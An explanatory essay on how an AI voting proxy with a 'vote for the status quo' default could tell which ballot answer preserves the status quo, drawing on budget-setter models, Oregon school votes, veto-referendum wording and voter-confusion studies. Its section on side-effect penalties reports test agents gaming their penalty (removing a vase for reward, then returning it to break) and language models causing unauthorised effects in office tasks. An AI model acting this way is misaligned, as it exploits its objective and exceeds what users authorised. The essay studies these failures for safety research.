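# Identifying which option counts as the status quo on a ballot

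## What a status-quo default asks of an AI voting proxy

An AI voting proxy casts or recommends votes on behalf of a person, its principal. The principal states some preferences, the proxy infers others from past choices, and for everything else it needs a standing instruction. An obvious one is "vote for the status quo when unsure". To follow it, the proxy must be able to tell which option is the status quo, which is hard on some ballots.

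Suppose the ballot includes a local measure to renew a sales tax for schools, which the proxy's principal has never mentioned. The town has collected the tax for ten years, but the law contains a sunset clause, so it expires next month unless voters renew it. Either vote could count as the status quo, because a "yes" keeps shoppers paying what they pay today, while a "no" leaves the law as written and lets the tax end.

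Californians face a version of this problem in November 2026. *Affordability Is the Top Issue on California's November Ballot* (Baldassare and Klaus, 2026) describes Proposition 3, which would make a temporary tax on high incomes permanent. Voters passed the tax in 2012 with an end date of 2018, then extended it in 2016 to 2030. The tax is still legally temporary, but the people who pay it may see it as permanent because it has already outlasted one end date.

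### What the default rule does

A default rule determines what the proxy does on an issue its principal never addressed. The proxy could, for example, vote for the status quo, abstain, or ask the principal.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose AI proxies for people who own shares through mutual funds, and their notation makes it easy to see where a default rule would have to go. For shareholder $i$ and proposal $k$, the proxy estimates

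$$P(y_{ik}=1 \mid x_i, p_k)$$

where $x_i$ stands for the shareholder's preferences, $p_k$ for the proposal, and $y_{ik}=1$ for approval. The fund adds up these estimates, weighting each by the size of the shareholder's stake, and then either splits its votes in proportion or casts them all with the majority.

If nothing in $x_i$ bears on the proposal, a sensible estimate is near one half. In a fund that splits its votes, a shareholder with an estimate of one half adds equally to both sides. The scheme has no default rule, and adding a status-quo default would mean replacing that estimate with a 1 or a 0. Because $y$ records only approval or disapproval, a person or a system would have to determine which value represents the status quo for each proposal.

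An AI voting proxy is likely to need its status-quo default often. Large fund managers already let investors choose a ready-made voting policy for their shares, with no AI involved, but only 2% of eligible retail investors opted in to Vanguard's pilot, according to Fulay and colleagues. People who won't pick a policy from a short menu are unlikely to brief a proxy at length. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders imagine ballots with hundreds of items, held more often than elections are now. On a ballot that long, the default could easily determine more votes than the principal's stated views do.

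Without a status-quo rule, a proxy may fall back on the model's own views. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "default stance" for the yes or no a language model gives on a policy when nobody has described a voter to it. The paper also borrows political theory's distinction between a delegate, who mirrors what the people they represent have expressed, and a trustee, who judges what would be good for them. On an issue the principal never raised, a delegate has nothing to mirror, and a trustee has to rely on a judgement that may be mostly the model's own. A status-quo rule is meant to avoid this problem, and the principal can at least read it in advance.

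### Why the status quo

A designer might choose a status-quo default out of caution. People have lived with the present arrangement and know roughly what it does, but they can only predict the effects of a proposal. A proxy that knows nothing of its principal's views on the matter has little justification for helping to change it.

A related reason is that a measure that passes may be hard to undo, while one that fails can come back at a later election. Proposition 1, on the same California ballot, would authorise $11.25 billion in housing bonds, and once the state has sold bonds it must repay them, even if voters change their minds. This argument is weaker than it looks, because proponents of a failed initiative may wait years for another chance, as the AI Frontiers essay points out. In the sales-tax case, rejection could even be the harder outcome to undo. If the tax lapses and the schools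 lay off teachers, a renewal two years later won't bring the same teachers back.

Baldassare and Klaus describe voting no as the historical default of Californians who have doubts about a policy's outcome. A proxy that did the same would be copying what many unsure voters already do, which seems respectable.

But the habit is to vote no, and a no vote doesn't always keep things as they are. A doubtful Californian who votes no on Proposition 3 votes to let the tax end in 2030. That vote suits someone who doesn't understand the measure and so wants to leave the law alone, but arguably not someone who doesn't want anything to change. So a designer who appeals to this habit still has to decide which of the two motives the proxy should copy.

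### Who gains from it

The main objection to the rule is that it takes sides. Voting for existing arrangements means voting for whoever does well out of them.

Corporate elections already have something close to a working example. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, reports that in September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved a programme under which individual shareholders can have their votes follow the board's recommendations automatically. Its stated aims are to raise low turnout and to offset the weight of institutions and activist investors. It also gives sitting directors a supply of votes from people who may not have read the proposal. (Following the board isn't quite the same as keeping the status quo. When the board itself proposes a merger, the automatic vote is a vote for change.)

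This worry is greater in public elections, where turnout is often lower among less affluent groups, as Schneier and Sanders note in the AI Frontiers essay. People who seldom vote would plausibly also give their proxies the fewest instructions, though this is a guess. If so, a status-quo rule would cast their votes for arrangements under which they are less well off, whereas staying home added no vote to either side.

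Defenders can reply that no default is neutral. Torrenzano argues that a shareholder who doesn't vote gives power to those who do. That's true, but an abstention doesn't change the margin, whereas a vote changes it by one.

A better reply is that the votes are the principal's own if the principal knowingly chose the rule. The strength of this reply depends on who chose it. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly, the director of the SEC's investment-management division, describes fund managers who let the recommendations of outside advisory firms stand as their default voting instructions. He says the managers can override these, but everyone knows how much effort it takes to override a default setting. If professionals with a legal duty to their clients leave a default in place, a voter who installs an app with "status quo" already ticked will probably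 do the same.

The rule is still defensible, but all this makes mistakes in applying it harder to excuse. A principal may accept a bias towards present arrangements for the sake of caution. But a proxy that picks the wrong option as the status quo votes for change while presenting it as the cautious choice, which the principal hasn't agreed to.

### Proxies in late 2026

The damage from such a mistake depends on whether the system advises or casts the vote itself. An adviser can explain both readings of the sales-tax question and let the person choose, but a system that casts the vote has to choose an answer itself. In practice the difference is smaller, because a person who accepts every recommendation has in effect let the adviser vote.

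The existing proxies for public ballots are research prototypes that predict preferences but don't cast votes. Many draw on "augmented democracy", the physicist César Hidalgo's 2018 proposal to use software agents to let citizens take part in decisions more often and in finer detail than choosing a representative allows. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) builds personal "digital twins" of this kind from choices that Brazilian volunteers made between pairs of proposals, out of 67 taken from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates of 2022. Each twin estimates what its owner would think of proposals the owner never saw. Gudiño-Rosero presents the twins as assistants and intermediaries, and as building blocks rather than a finished system.

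Schneier and Sanders also start with a proxy that gives advice. It wouldn't need to consult its owner when their past behaviour makes the answer clear, but would ask when it isn't confident. They raise the idea of authorising the proxy to cast the vote "far more speculatively".

Shareholder voting has gone further toward AI proxies, partly because shareholders have long let others vote for them. In January 2026, JPMorgan Chase's asset-management arm dropped the outside firms that had advised it on US company votes and turned to an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ. Banking Dive reported that the bank would complete the switch in the first quarter.

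Accounts differ on how much the platform decides. Torrenzano writes that the bank relies solely on an AI-driven voting platform. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, describes a system that manages the voting, analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* also describes the AI as assisting with the votes. Proxy IQ is probably an adviser, as the last two accounts suggest. It also serves an asset manager, so it isn't the kind of personal proxy Schneier and Sanders have in mind.

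In his speech, Daly favours the same division of labour. He hopes for AI agents that check hundreds of company filings against a manager's stated values and draft recommendations for people to review. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he also said models able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement. He was speaking for himself, not the Commission. Giving each small investor a representative trained on their own views remains a proposal, and Fulay and colleagues say it needs real pilots with asset managers.

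The boldest plans concern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies that make decisions by a vote of the people who hold their digital tokens. A vote there is already a software transaction, so a program that casts one needs little new infrastructure. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal agents that would learn from a member's past actions and vote automatically. This summary of his proposal comes from a competitor, BeTrueCore. Its article *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with him that apathy and concentrated power are problems, but argues that the vote should stay with the human. DAOs may be a poor setting for the idea, since Fortune (2026) reported that a few large holders often determine the results and that founders and investors have lost enthusiasm for DAOs.

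### What the proxy finds on the ballot

Most of the difficulty in identifying the status quo comes from the ballot and the law behind it, so the basic kinds of ballot measure matter.

An initiative proposes a new law, or the repeal of an old one, and reaches the ballot by petition. A legislature can also put measures on the ballot itself. Baldassare and Klaus count nine initiatives and five legislative measures among California's fourteen propositions for November 2026. In a veto referendum, opponents of a law the legislature has just passed gather signatures against it, and voters decide whether the law stands.

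Each measure also has a polarity, meaning whether "yes" or "no" is the vote for change. Proposition 2 would raise the share of state tax revenue that California may set aside each year from 10 to 20 percent, so "yes" is clearly the vote for change. For a renewal like the sales tax, polarity depends on which baseline counts as the status quo, and there are at least three candidates. Current policy is what is done in practice on the day of the vote. Current law is what the law in force provides, including any expiration date. Reversion is what takes effect if the measure fails.

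Current practice, current law and the outcome if a measure fails usually give the same baseline. On Proposition 2, the limit is 10 percent in practice and in law, and it stays at 10 percent if the measure fails, so a proxy can vote no under a status-quo rule without asking which baseline its principal had in mind. The hard cases are those where the baselines differ. This can happen in a veto referendum, because the newest law on the books may not be in effect on election day. Measures on the same ballot can also affect each other. Business groups sponsored Propositions 41 and 42 to counter Proposition 40, a one-time tax on billionaires, in case it passes, so what a "no" on either of them leaves in place depends partly on the result of Proposition 40.

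The school sales tax is the simplest case in which the definitions of the status quo conflict. The town collects the tax today, so a proxy told to default to the status quo votes "yes" if that means current policy. The tax ends next month under both current law and reversion, so under either of those definitions the same instruction produces a "no" vote.

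## Choosing a baseline: current policy, current law or what follows if the measure fails

Most people would say the status quo on a school tax is current policy, the rate they pay today. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes on local budgets and uses the term for the reversion, which is whatever prevails if voters reject the proposal. A designer who takes the term from this paper could easily give the proxy a baseline that its principal didn't have in mind.

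### The case for and against each baseline

Current policy best fits the cautious motive behind the default rule, but it may not be on the ballot. Suppose a school district spends 100 this year and the ballot proposes 130 for next year, but spending will fall to 40 if the measure fails. Nobody can vote for 100, so the proxy has to pick the option nearer to it. That is easy with budgets because the amounts can be compared directly. It's much harder if a mild rent law is about to lapse and the ballot offers a strict one or none.

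Even when spending is the proxy for the status quo, it isn't obvious whether to hold constant the number of dollars or what they buy. If prices and wages rise, a district that spends the same number of dollars next year may have to cut teaching.

Current law is written down, so a proxy can cite the provision it relied on and the principal can check it. This baseline also respects the limits that came with the original decision. If a proxy votes to make California's high-income tax permanent because people already pay it, the proxy disregards the end date that voters agreed to. But law and practice can differ. If a city stopped enforcing its ban on street vending ten years ago, repealing the ban would change little in practice, and a proxy that votes no to preserve current law isn't protecting anything its principal would notice.

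The reversion is practical because it is always one of the outcomes on offer, so the proxy never has to measure distances. The drawback is that the rule more or less becomes "vote no", even where a no vote closes the schools. The reversion is also partly a forecast, because the law may provide for one outcome if a measure fails while a court ruling, a rival measure or a second vote brings about another.

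### How a low reversion raises the budget

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the reversion matters even when it never takes effect. A single body, such as a school superintendent's office, proposes a budget. Voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, spending goes to the reversion level $r$, which the law fixes in advance. The proposer wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what voters want.

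Take a voter whose ideal level of spending is $v$, with $r$ below $v$, and suppose this voter minds a dollar too much exactly as much as a dollar too little. The voter accepts a proposal $x$ if it is at least as close to $v$ as the reversion is:

$$|x-v| \le v-r, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad r \le x \le 2v-r$$

Only the upper end matters to the proposer. If $v=100$ and $r=80$, the voter will accept up to 120; if $r=40$, up to 160. Lowering the reversion by a dollar raises the most this voter will approve by a dollar. The voter would prefer 100 to either figure but cannot put 100 on the ballot.

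If all voters have preferences of this shape, the voter with the median ideal point decides the result. The formula $2v-r$ requires the extra assumption of symmetry. Romer and Rosenthal assume only that a voter's satisfaction rises up to the ideal point and falls beyond it. That is enough to prove that, when the reversion is below the median ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget a proposer can pass, but it isn't enough to calculate a figure such as 160. When the reversion is at or above the median ideal, the proposer can't pass a budget larger than the reversion.

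They applied this reasoning to bills then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. The bills were meant to cut waste, but an agency whose programme most legislators want to keep could use the threat of a zero budget to get more money.

Suppose an AI proxy votes on behalf of someone who has never mentioned schools. The district spends 100 today, and spending falls to 40 if the measure fails. A proxy that treats the fall to 40 as the status quo votes no on every proposal. This includes a budget of 100, the only one that would keep spending unchanged, so the proxy is voting for a 60 percent cut. A proxy that uses current law as its baseline votes the same way if the law already includes the fall to 40.

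A proxy that picks the option nearest to current policy compares the proposal's distance from 100 with the reversion's distance, which is 60. It votes yes on any budget between 40 and 160 (at either end the two options tie). A voter with an ideal point of 100 would behave the same way, so the proxy in effect assumes that its principal thinks current spending is exactly right. A proposer who knows the rule can therefore win the proxy's vote for an increase of nearly 60 percent.

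The problem grows if the baseline moves. If a budget of just under 160 passes, next year's current policy is about 160, while the reversion stays at 40. The same proxy will then accept almost 280. A designer could prevent this by fixing the baseline at an earlier date, or by letting the proxy vote yes only on budgets within, for example, 10 percent of today's spending. But under the second rule, the proxy would abstain on a budget of 115 and so do nothing to prevent the fall to 40.

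### Evidence from Oregon's school budgets

Oregon's old school-finance law makes a good test of the model, because it separated the reversion from current spending for reasons half a century old. A district could levy a certain amount without a vote and had to ask voters each year for anything more. Romer and Rosenthal give the amount, slightly simplified, as

$$E = \text{BASE} \times 1.06^{\,t-1916}$$

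where $t$ is the year and BASE depends on what the district spent in 1916. By 1971 the multiplier had reached about 25. A district with no base in 1916 still had an amount of zero, however much it had spent the year before. Under this formula even current law wasn't a standstill, since it allowed a rise of 6 percent a year.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that voted on school budgets for 1971–72. They estimated the proposals and vote results jointly, controlling for family income, the tax cost to a household and students per family. They estimated that schools could not stay open if the reversion, the budget that applies when a proposal fails, was below $211 per student. Districts with reversions just below this threshold proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it.

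That supports the idea that proposers gain from the threat of closure, but not the dollar-for-dollar trade in $2v-r$. Above the threshold, proposals rose somewhat with the reversion, whereas the simple model predicts a fall. A version of the model in which the proposer can't predict turnout allows either direction. The 160 in the example is therefore best read as an illustration of the incentive, since real budgets may respond much less.

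A later change in the law gave a more direct test. Before 1987 the reversion in Oregon was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" set it at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. In the worked example this moves $r$ from 40 to 100, and the most the voter will accept drops from 160 to 100. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used the change to re-examine the theory in *The twilight of the setter* and found that the safety net sharply limited the proposer's ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion. In one respect this is better evidence than the 1971 comparison, in which districts with a low 1916 base may have differed from the others in ways the model left out.

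The safety net also made current policy a better proxy for the reversion. A no vote now kept funding at or above last year's dollar amount, so the two were nearly the same, apart from inflation.

Not every proposer exploits a low reversion. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) found that in Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986, large districts used low reversions and implicit threats of closure to get more than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found a similar split by size among 544 New York districts in 1975–76, with small districts proposing budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. A proxy that votes for the option nearest current policy probably does less harm in a small district, where the proposal is likely to be reasonable.

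### The same choice in AI research on side effects

AI researchers had to choose a baseline when they tried to stop agents from causing needless damage while doing a task. One method is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent acts, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) is an early comparison of three baselines, tested in small grid worlds.

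When the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to keep the world as it was when the agent was switched on. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, and the agent can reach its goal just as fast without touching the dish. Under two of the three distance measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because letting the diner eat it would have changed the world irreversibly.

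The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The diner would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. But another test rewarded the agent for taking a vase off the belt before it reached the end and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken in the baseline.

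Stepwise inaction compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This baseline avoided both failures, but it can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Simulating the future after each action catches some of these cases, but it doesn't help with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing there for a moment means a crash, so the penalty misses any smaller damage that the crash would also have caused.

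For a ballot, the starting-state baseline corresponds to current policy, and the inaction baseline corresponds roughly to what follows if the measure fails. Neither baseline is enough to tell the agent that it should leave the sushi on the belt but rescue the vase. An expiring law raises the same difficulty, because neither baseline contains information about what the legislators intended. If they meant the law to end, a proxy that votes to renew it is like the agent taking the diner's sushi, but if they only wanted a review, a proxy that lets it lapse is like the agent letting the vase break. Stepwise inaction shares a weakness with a proxy that resets its baseline every year, since both treat whatever has already happened as normal.

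Later work hasn't settled the choice. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) turned against the stepwise baseline because of one example. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the broken vase is the default outcome once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close it. They recommended running the baseline from the start instead. They also stressed that what happens by default may be neither safe nor good, and left open how to choose a baseline.

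Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that no existing baseline could encourage the agent to close the door without also encouraging it to put the rescued vase back on the belt, and they called for a new one. Yet *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses stepwise inaction, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes "no action" as a common baseline. The evidence also comes from very simple settings. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that these measures are hard to apply where an agent can't observe the whole environment, and an agent certainly can't observe everything about a town and its laws.

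A different approach is to judge side effects by what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 11 language models on 201 office tasks and reports unauthorised effects in 15.2 percent of runs, with the highest risk where the instructions were ambiguous. This approach would suit a proxy whose principal had said which baseline they meant, but "Vote for the status quo" on its own is ambiguous because it doesn't specify one.

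### Wanting no change and wanting not to act

Some people who ask for the status quo may really want to avoid acting. The two wishes are easy to confuse because keeping things as they are usually takes no action. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated them with cases in which change happens unless someone objects. In one, an investment manager will move a client's shares into another company if the client says nothing.

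In their second experiment, 50 people chose between pairs of student loans, library rules, insurance policies and similar options. The researchers varied which option was already in place and which one required action. When a person chose differently in two versions that differed only in which option required action, 72 percent of those conflicting choices favoured doing nothing. When the versions differed only in which option was in place, 51 percent of the conflicting choices favoured the existing option, which is no better than chance.

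Much of what looks like attachment to the status quo may therefore be reluctance to act. On a ballot, though, yes and no both require a mark, and the only way not to act is to leave the question blank. In versions of the experiment where people had to press a key for either option, 62 percent of the conflicting choices favoured the option already in place, significantly more than half. People may therefore mildly prefer the present state when doing nothing is not an option. The choices were hypothetical and the subjects came from a university campus, so this is weak evidence about voters.

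The choice of baseline affects how a designer explains the rule. Someone who dislikes change probably wants the current-policy baseline. Someone who doesn't want to be responsible for the outcome may be better served by abstention, since voting for the reversion is still an act and can help end a service. The proxy would learn more from the answer to a specific question than from the words "status quo", so the designer could ask during setup: "If a service will end unless voters renew it, should I vote to keep it, vote to let it end, or leave the question blank?"

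### When the reversion itself is unclear

A principal who chooses the reversion as the baseline may still not have given the proxy a clear instruction. Oregon law fixed the reversion by formula, but the effect of a no vote was hard to predict because districts could hold several votes a year, up to eight in some years. Of the 111 districts that Ladha and colleagues studied, 42 lost their first vote, and all 42 passed a budget later, 25 of them on the second attempt. In 19 of the 42, the second proposal was the same as the first or slightly larger. A proxy that voted no the first time because it expected spending to fall to the legal reversion would have mispredicted the outcome, even though it understood the law correctly. Still, some Oregon districts did shut their schools for months after failed votes.

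Voters misjudged the reversion too. Ladha and colleagues estimated that people voted as if state aid, which averaged about $229 per student, didn't exist. If they had counted it, nearly every district's reversion would have been above the $211 threshold. A proxy could avoid that mistake by adding the aid to the local levy, but it couldn't look up whether the school board would try again.

On other ballots, even the law that would apply if a measure failed is uncertain on election day, as with California's billionaire tax and the two measures written to counter it. When a petition has suspended a newly passed law, the proxy has to work out whether a no vote would bring the new law into force or leave the old one in place.

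## Working out what a yes vote and a no vote do

A proxy that has a baseline still has to find out which answer on the ballot preserves it, because the effect of "yes" and "no" differs between states. Ballotpedia's *California enacts changes to veto referendum ballot language* (2023) counts 23 states where citizens can force a veto referendum. A "yes" vote formerly kept the challenged law in California, but it repeals the law in Alaska, Maine and Wyoming.

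The difference comes from an ambiguity about what voters are deciding. In January 2018, a South Dakota House committee backed a bill on how to word ballot questions about referred laws. State senator Jim Bolin explained in SDPB's *Bill Seeks To Clarify Referred Law Ballot Questions, Critics Say It Doesn't* (2018) that people might be voting on the original law or on its referral to the ballot. A "yes" vote keeps the law under the first reading and rejects it under the second, which is the reading used in the bill.

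This ambiguity also affects the reversion baseline, which depends on what counts as "the measure" failing. If the measure is the new law, its failure leaves the old rules in place, but if the measure is the request to reject that law, its failure means the new law stands. A designer who uses this baseline for veto referendums should define it as the rules that apply if voters reject the new law, so that it doesn't depend on how an official worded the question.

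### Leaving the wording until last

A proxy can avoid most polarity mistakes by working in this order:

1. Find the legal act that the vote will approve or reject, such as a statute, a constitutional amendment or the renewal of a tax.
2. Write out what the law will be if "yes" wins and what it will be if "no" wins, naming the policy each time.
3. Compare both outcomes with the baseline and choose the one that matches, or the nearer one if neither does.
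4. Read the question as printed and check that its plain meaning agrees with step 2.

In step 2, the proxy should work out the effect of each answer from the election code, the text of the act or an official explanation. It should read the printed question last, because words like "new", "keep" and "reject" suggest an answer before the proxy knows what that answer does. This order may also help if the language model behind the proxy is biased towards "yes" or "no".

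Arizona's Proposition 305 (2018) shows why it is useful to work out what each vote does. It concerned a 2017 law on school vouchers, which are public money that parents can spend on private schools. Vouchers had been limited to groups such as children with disabilities and foster children. The law opened them to every pupil but capped the total at 30,000 by 2022. Opponents gathered enough signatures to put the law on hold and force a vote. The Morrison Institute for Public Policy's *Understanding Arizona's Propositions* explains that the expansion would take effect if "yes" won, and the existing programme would stay the same if "no" won.

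Under the current-policy baseline, the status-quo vote was "no". More than 100,000 people had signed to put the question on the ballot, and to stop the expansion they then had to vote "no", a situation the Arizona Daily Star compared to *Alice in Wonderland*. Voters rejected the expansion, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 305, Expansion of Empowerment Scholarship Accounts Referendum (2018)*.

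Summarising the outcomes as "expand" and "don't expand" leaves out a legal effect of the "yes" vote. Arizona's constitution makes it hard for legislators to change a law that voters have approved, so a "yes" would apparently have made the cap hard to change as well as the expansion. AZPM's *Voucher vote creates dilemma for school choice supporters* quotes a pro-voucher spokeswoman who thought a "no" might give more children vouchers in the end. The status-quo vote is still "no", but a principal who asked the proxy to explain it would want to know about this legal effect.

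### Questions where the obvious reading is wrong

Before 2023, Californians voting in a veto referendum decided whether a statute should be adopted, so a "yes" vote upheld it. The California Senate Committee on Elections and Constitutional Amendments (2023) called this counterintuitive, because the people who forced the vote had to campaign for a "no". By contrast, a "yes" vote on an initiative to repeal a law is a vote against that law. Washington's Initiative 2109 aimed to repeal a capital gains tax, so opponents of the tax had to vote "yes" (KIRO 7, 2024).

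California changed its labels with *Assembly Bill No. 421* (2023), or AB 421. The question now begins "Should California keep or overturn a law passed in" and then gives the year and the subject. The answers are "Keep the law" and "Overturn the law". The League of Women Voters of California supported the change because it had seen "enormous voter confusion" under the old labels. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that voters previously judged the law itself, as the legislature had, whereas the new question asks them to second-guess the legislature.

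The new wording doesn't change the legal effect of a proxy's vote, though the Chamber may be right that it changes how people think about the choice. The labels make step 2 easier, but they don't identify the status quo. Under AB 421, a challenged law has no effect until voters keep it, so "Keep the law" can bring in a rule that has never applied. A proxy that took "keep" to mean "no change" would then be voting for change. The new labels cover only statewide referendums, so a proxy may still see "yes" and "no" on a city referendum.

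Nebraska labels its answers "Retain" and "Repeal". In 2016 Nebraskans voted on a law that had abolished the death penalty. "Retain" meant keeping the law and ending the death penalty, while "Repeal" meant cancelling the law and keeping the death penalty. Most voters chose "Repeal". The labels accurately described what would happen to the law, but anyone who thought they referred to the death penalty itself would have voted against their own preference.

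In Maine's June 2018 referendum, "yes" was the vote for keeping the status quo. In 2016, voters had adopted ranked-choice voting, in which people rank candidates by preference. The legislature then passed a law delaying it, and a petition forced a vote on whether to reject the delay. "Yes" won, which kept ranked-choice voting; a "no" result would have let the delay take effect. A proxy that treated "no" as the cautious answer would have voted to suspend a system that Maine was using for its primaries that same day.

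The table shows what a yes vote and a no vote do on each of these questions. The last column gives the status-quo vote for a proxy whose baseline is current policy. That baseline excludes the challenged laws, which the petitions had put on hold, but includes the tax that Washington was still collecting.

| Question | New rule at stake | Vote for the new rule | Vote that leaves earlier rules in place |
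|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 2018 | Wider access to school vouchers | Yes | No |
| Nebraska, 2016 | Abolition of the death penalty | Retain | Repeal |
| Maine, June 2018 | Delay of ranked-choice voting | No | Yes |
| Washington Initiative 2109, 2024 | Repeal of the capital gains tax | Yes | No |
| California referendums under AB 421 | The challenged law | Keep the law | Overturn the law |

### How often people vote against their own view

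Many Arizonans seem to have misread Proposition 305. Education Week (2018) reports a poll by Suffolk University and the *Arizona Republic* in which 41 percent of registered voters supported the voucher expansion, 32 percent opposed it and 27 percent were undecided. Fifty-one percent of Democrats said they would vote to expand vouchers, compared with 29 percent of Republicans, the opposite of what the parties' usual positions would predict. After a reporter explained the measure to three of the people polled, a Democrat and an independent switched to "no" and a Republican switched to "yes".

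Three people are too few to generalise from, and some Democrats do favour vouchers, so the poll can't establish how many had the question backwards. Binder (2010), in *Getting it Right or Playing it Safe?*, a dissertation at the University of California, San Diego, measured this more directly by comparing people's votes on 22 propositions in California and Washington with their answers to a plain question about the policy. Overall, almost 80 percent voted in line with their stated view. The share was 92 percent on a California measure requiring doctors to notify a parent before a minor's abortion, but only 60 percent on a Washington measure limiting state spending.

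For seven of the measures, Binder also asked people whether they found the proposition confusing, and between 19 and 56 percent said they did, depending on the measure. These voters were less likely than the others to vote in line with their own views on all seven measures, and four of the differences were statistically significant. On the Washington spending limit, 53 percent of confused voters voted in line with their views, little better than chance, compared with 68 percent of the others. The samples were modest (320 people for one of the Washington measures), and the California exit polls came from San Diego alone.

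Some of the remaining 20 percent may have understood the ballot. Binder asked people whether utilities should have to supply more renewable power even at higher cost. He counted a "no" on California's 2008 renewable-energy measure as a mistake if the person had said yes to that question. But he concedes that some of these people may have liked the goal and disliked the measure, which set targets the utilities were unlikely to meet.

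Wrong-way votes also tend to cancel out. When Binder recalculated the seven results as if nobody were confused, only the renewable-energy measure changed from losing to winning. The Los Angeles Times editorial *When it comes to voting in California, yes should mean yes*, which supports AB 421, concedes that nobody can know whether confusion has ever changed a result.

A proxy's mistakes may not cancel in the same way. Confused people err in both directions, but if thousands of principals use the same software and it misreads a question, all of its default votes are wrong in the same direction. A proxy that infers preferences from past votes may also learn some of those preferences backwards.

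A proxy can also use endorsements as a quick check on what a yes or no vote does. Binder found that voters who knew where a prominent group or politician stood were more likely to vote in line with their own views, and the difference was significant on three of the four measures he tested. In Arizona, the group that organised the petition against the voucher law also campaigned for a "no" vote. A proxy that had taken "no" to be the vote for vouchers could have caught its mistake by checking that group's position.

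### Whether doubtful voters choose "no" or the status quo

Unsure people who vote "no" might be doing so out of a preference for the word "no" or for leaving things as they are. On an ordinary initiative, "no" leaves things as they are, so both habits produce the same vote. They can be told apart only on a question where "yes" keeps things as they are.

Confused voters may be less inclined to vote "no" than is commonly thought. Christopher Adolph, a political scientist at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that research suggests uncertain people often vote "no". Binder tested the idea on 14 propositions, controlling for party and, where he could, for views on the policy. Confused voters were significantly more likely to vote "no" on only four. On California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, they were less likely than other voters to vote "no". This could be due to error, since 71 percent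 of his sample voted "no" and random mistakes would mostly have added "yes" votes.

Even the four positive results can't distinguish a habit of voting "no" from a habit of voting for the status quo, because "no" was also the status quo vote. Washington's Initiative 960, the spending limit, comes closest to a test. It was meant to reaffirm an existing requirement for a two-thirds majority to raise taxes, so a "yes" vote arguably kept the status quo, or roughly so. Confusion had no clear effect there in either direction.

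California's veto referendums don't show whether voters tend to vote "no" or tend to keep existing rules. Ballotpedia reports that by 2023 voters had decided 50 of these referendums and repealed the law in 29, so "no" won 58 percent of the time. But a successful petition freezes the new law, so "no" usually kept the earlier rules too. Petitioners also presumably pick laws they think they can defeat.

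People in survey experiments respond to what they believe the current law is. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly assigned different wordings for five policies affecting minority groups. Status quo bias changed the share voting for a measure by 5 to 8 percentage points, and it affected the least informed people most. The paper's online appendix describes a check that excludes people whose state's law didn't match the version they read.

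The later *AAPOR 2022 Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments* (2023) compared three wordings with about 6,000 respondents: an ordinary survey question, one that emphasised the status quo, and the language of a ballot initiative. The policies were Medicaid expansion, background checks for gun buyers, marijuana legalisation and parental consent for abortion. Data for Progress' *What Can Ballot Initiatives Defending Abortion Rights Tell Us About Public Opinion* reports that, on parental consent and notification, the status quo and ballot wordings both reduced support by 6 to 7 points on average compared with the ordinary question. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, ran the survey partly to help campaigns read their polls. If opposing the proposal also meant keeping the existing law, the drop could reflect a tendency to vote no or a tendency to favour the status quo.

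In Ritov and Baron's key-press experiment, subjects mildly preferred the existing option. The word "no" can't explain this preference, since the options had no such labels. But the subjects weren't voting on laws, so the result may not apply to ballots.

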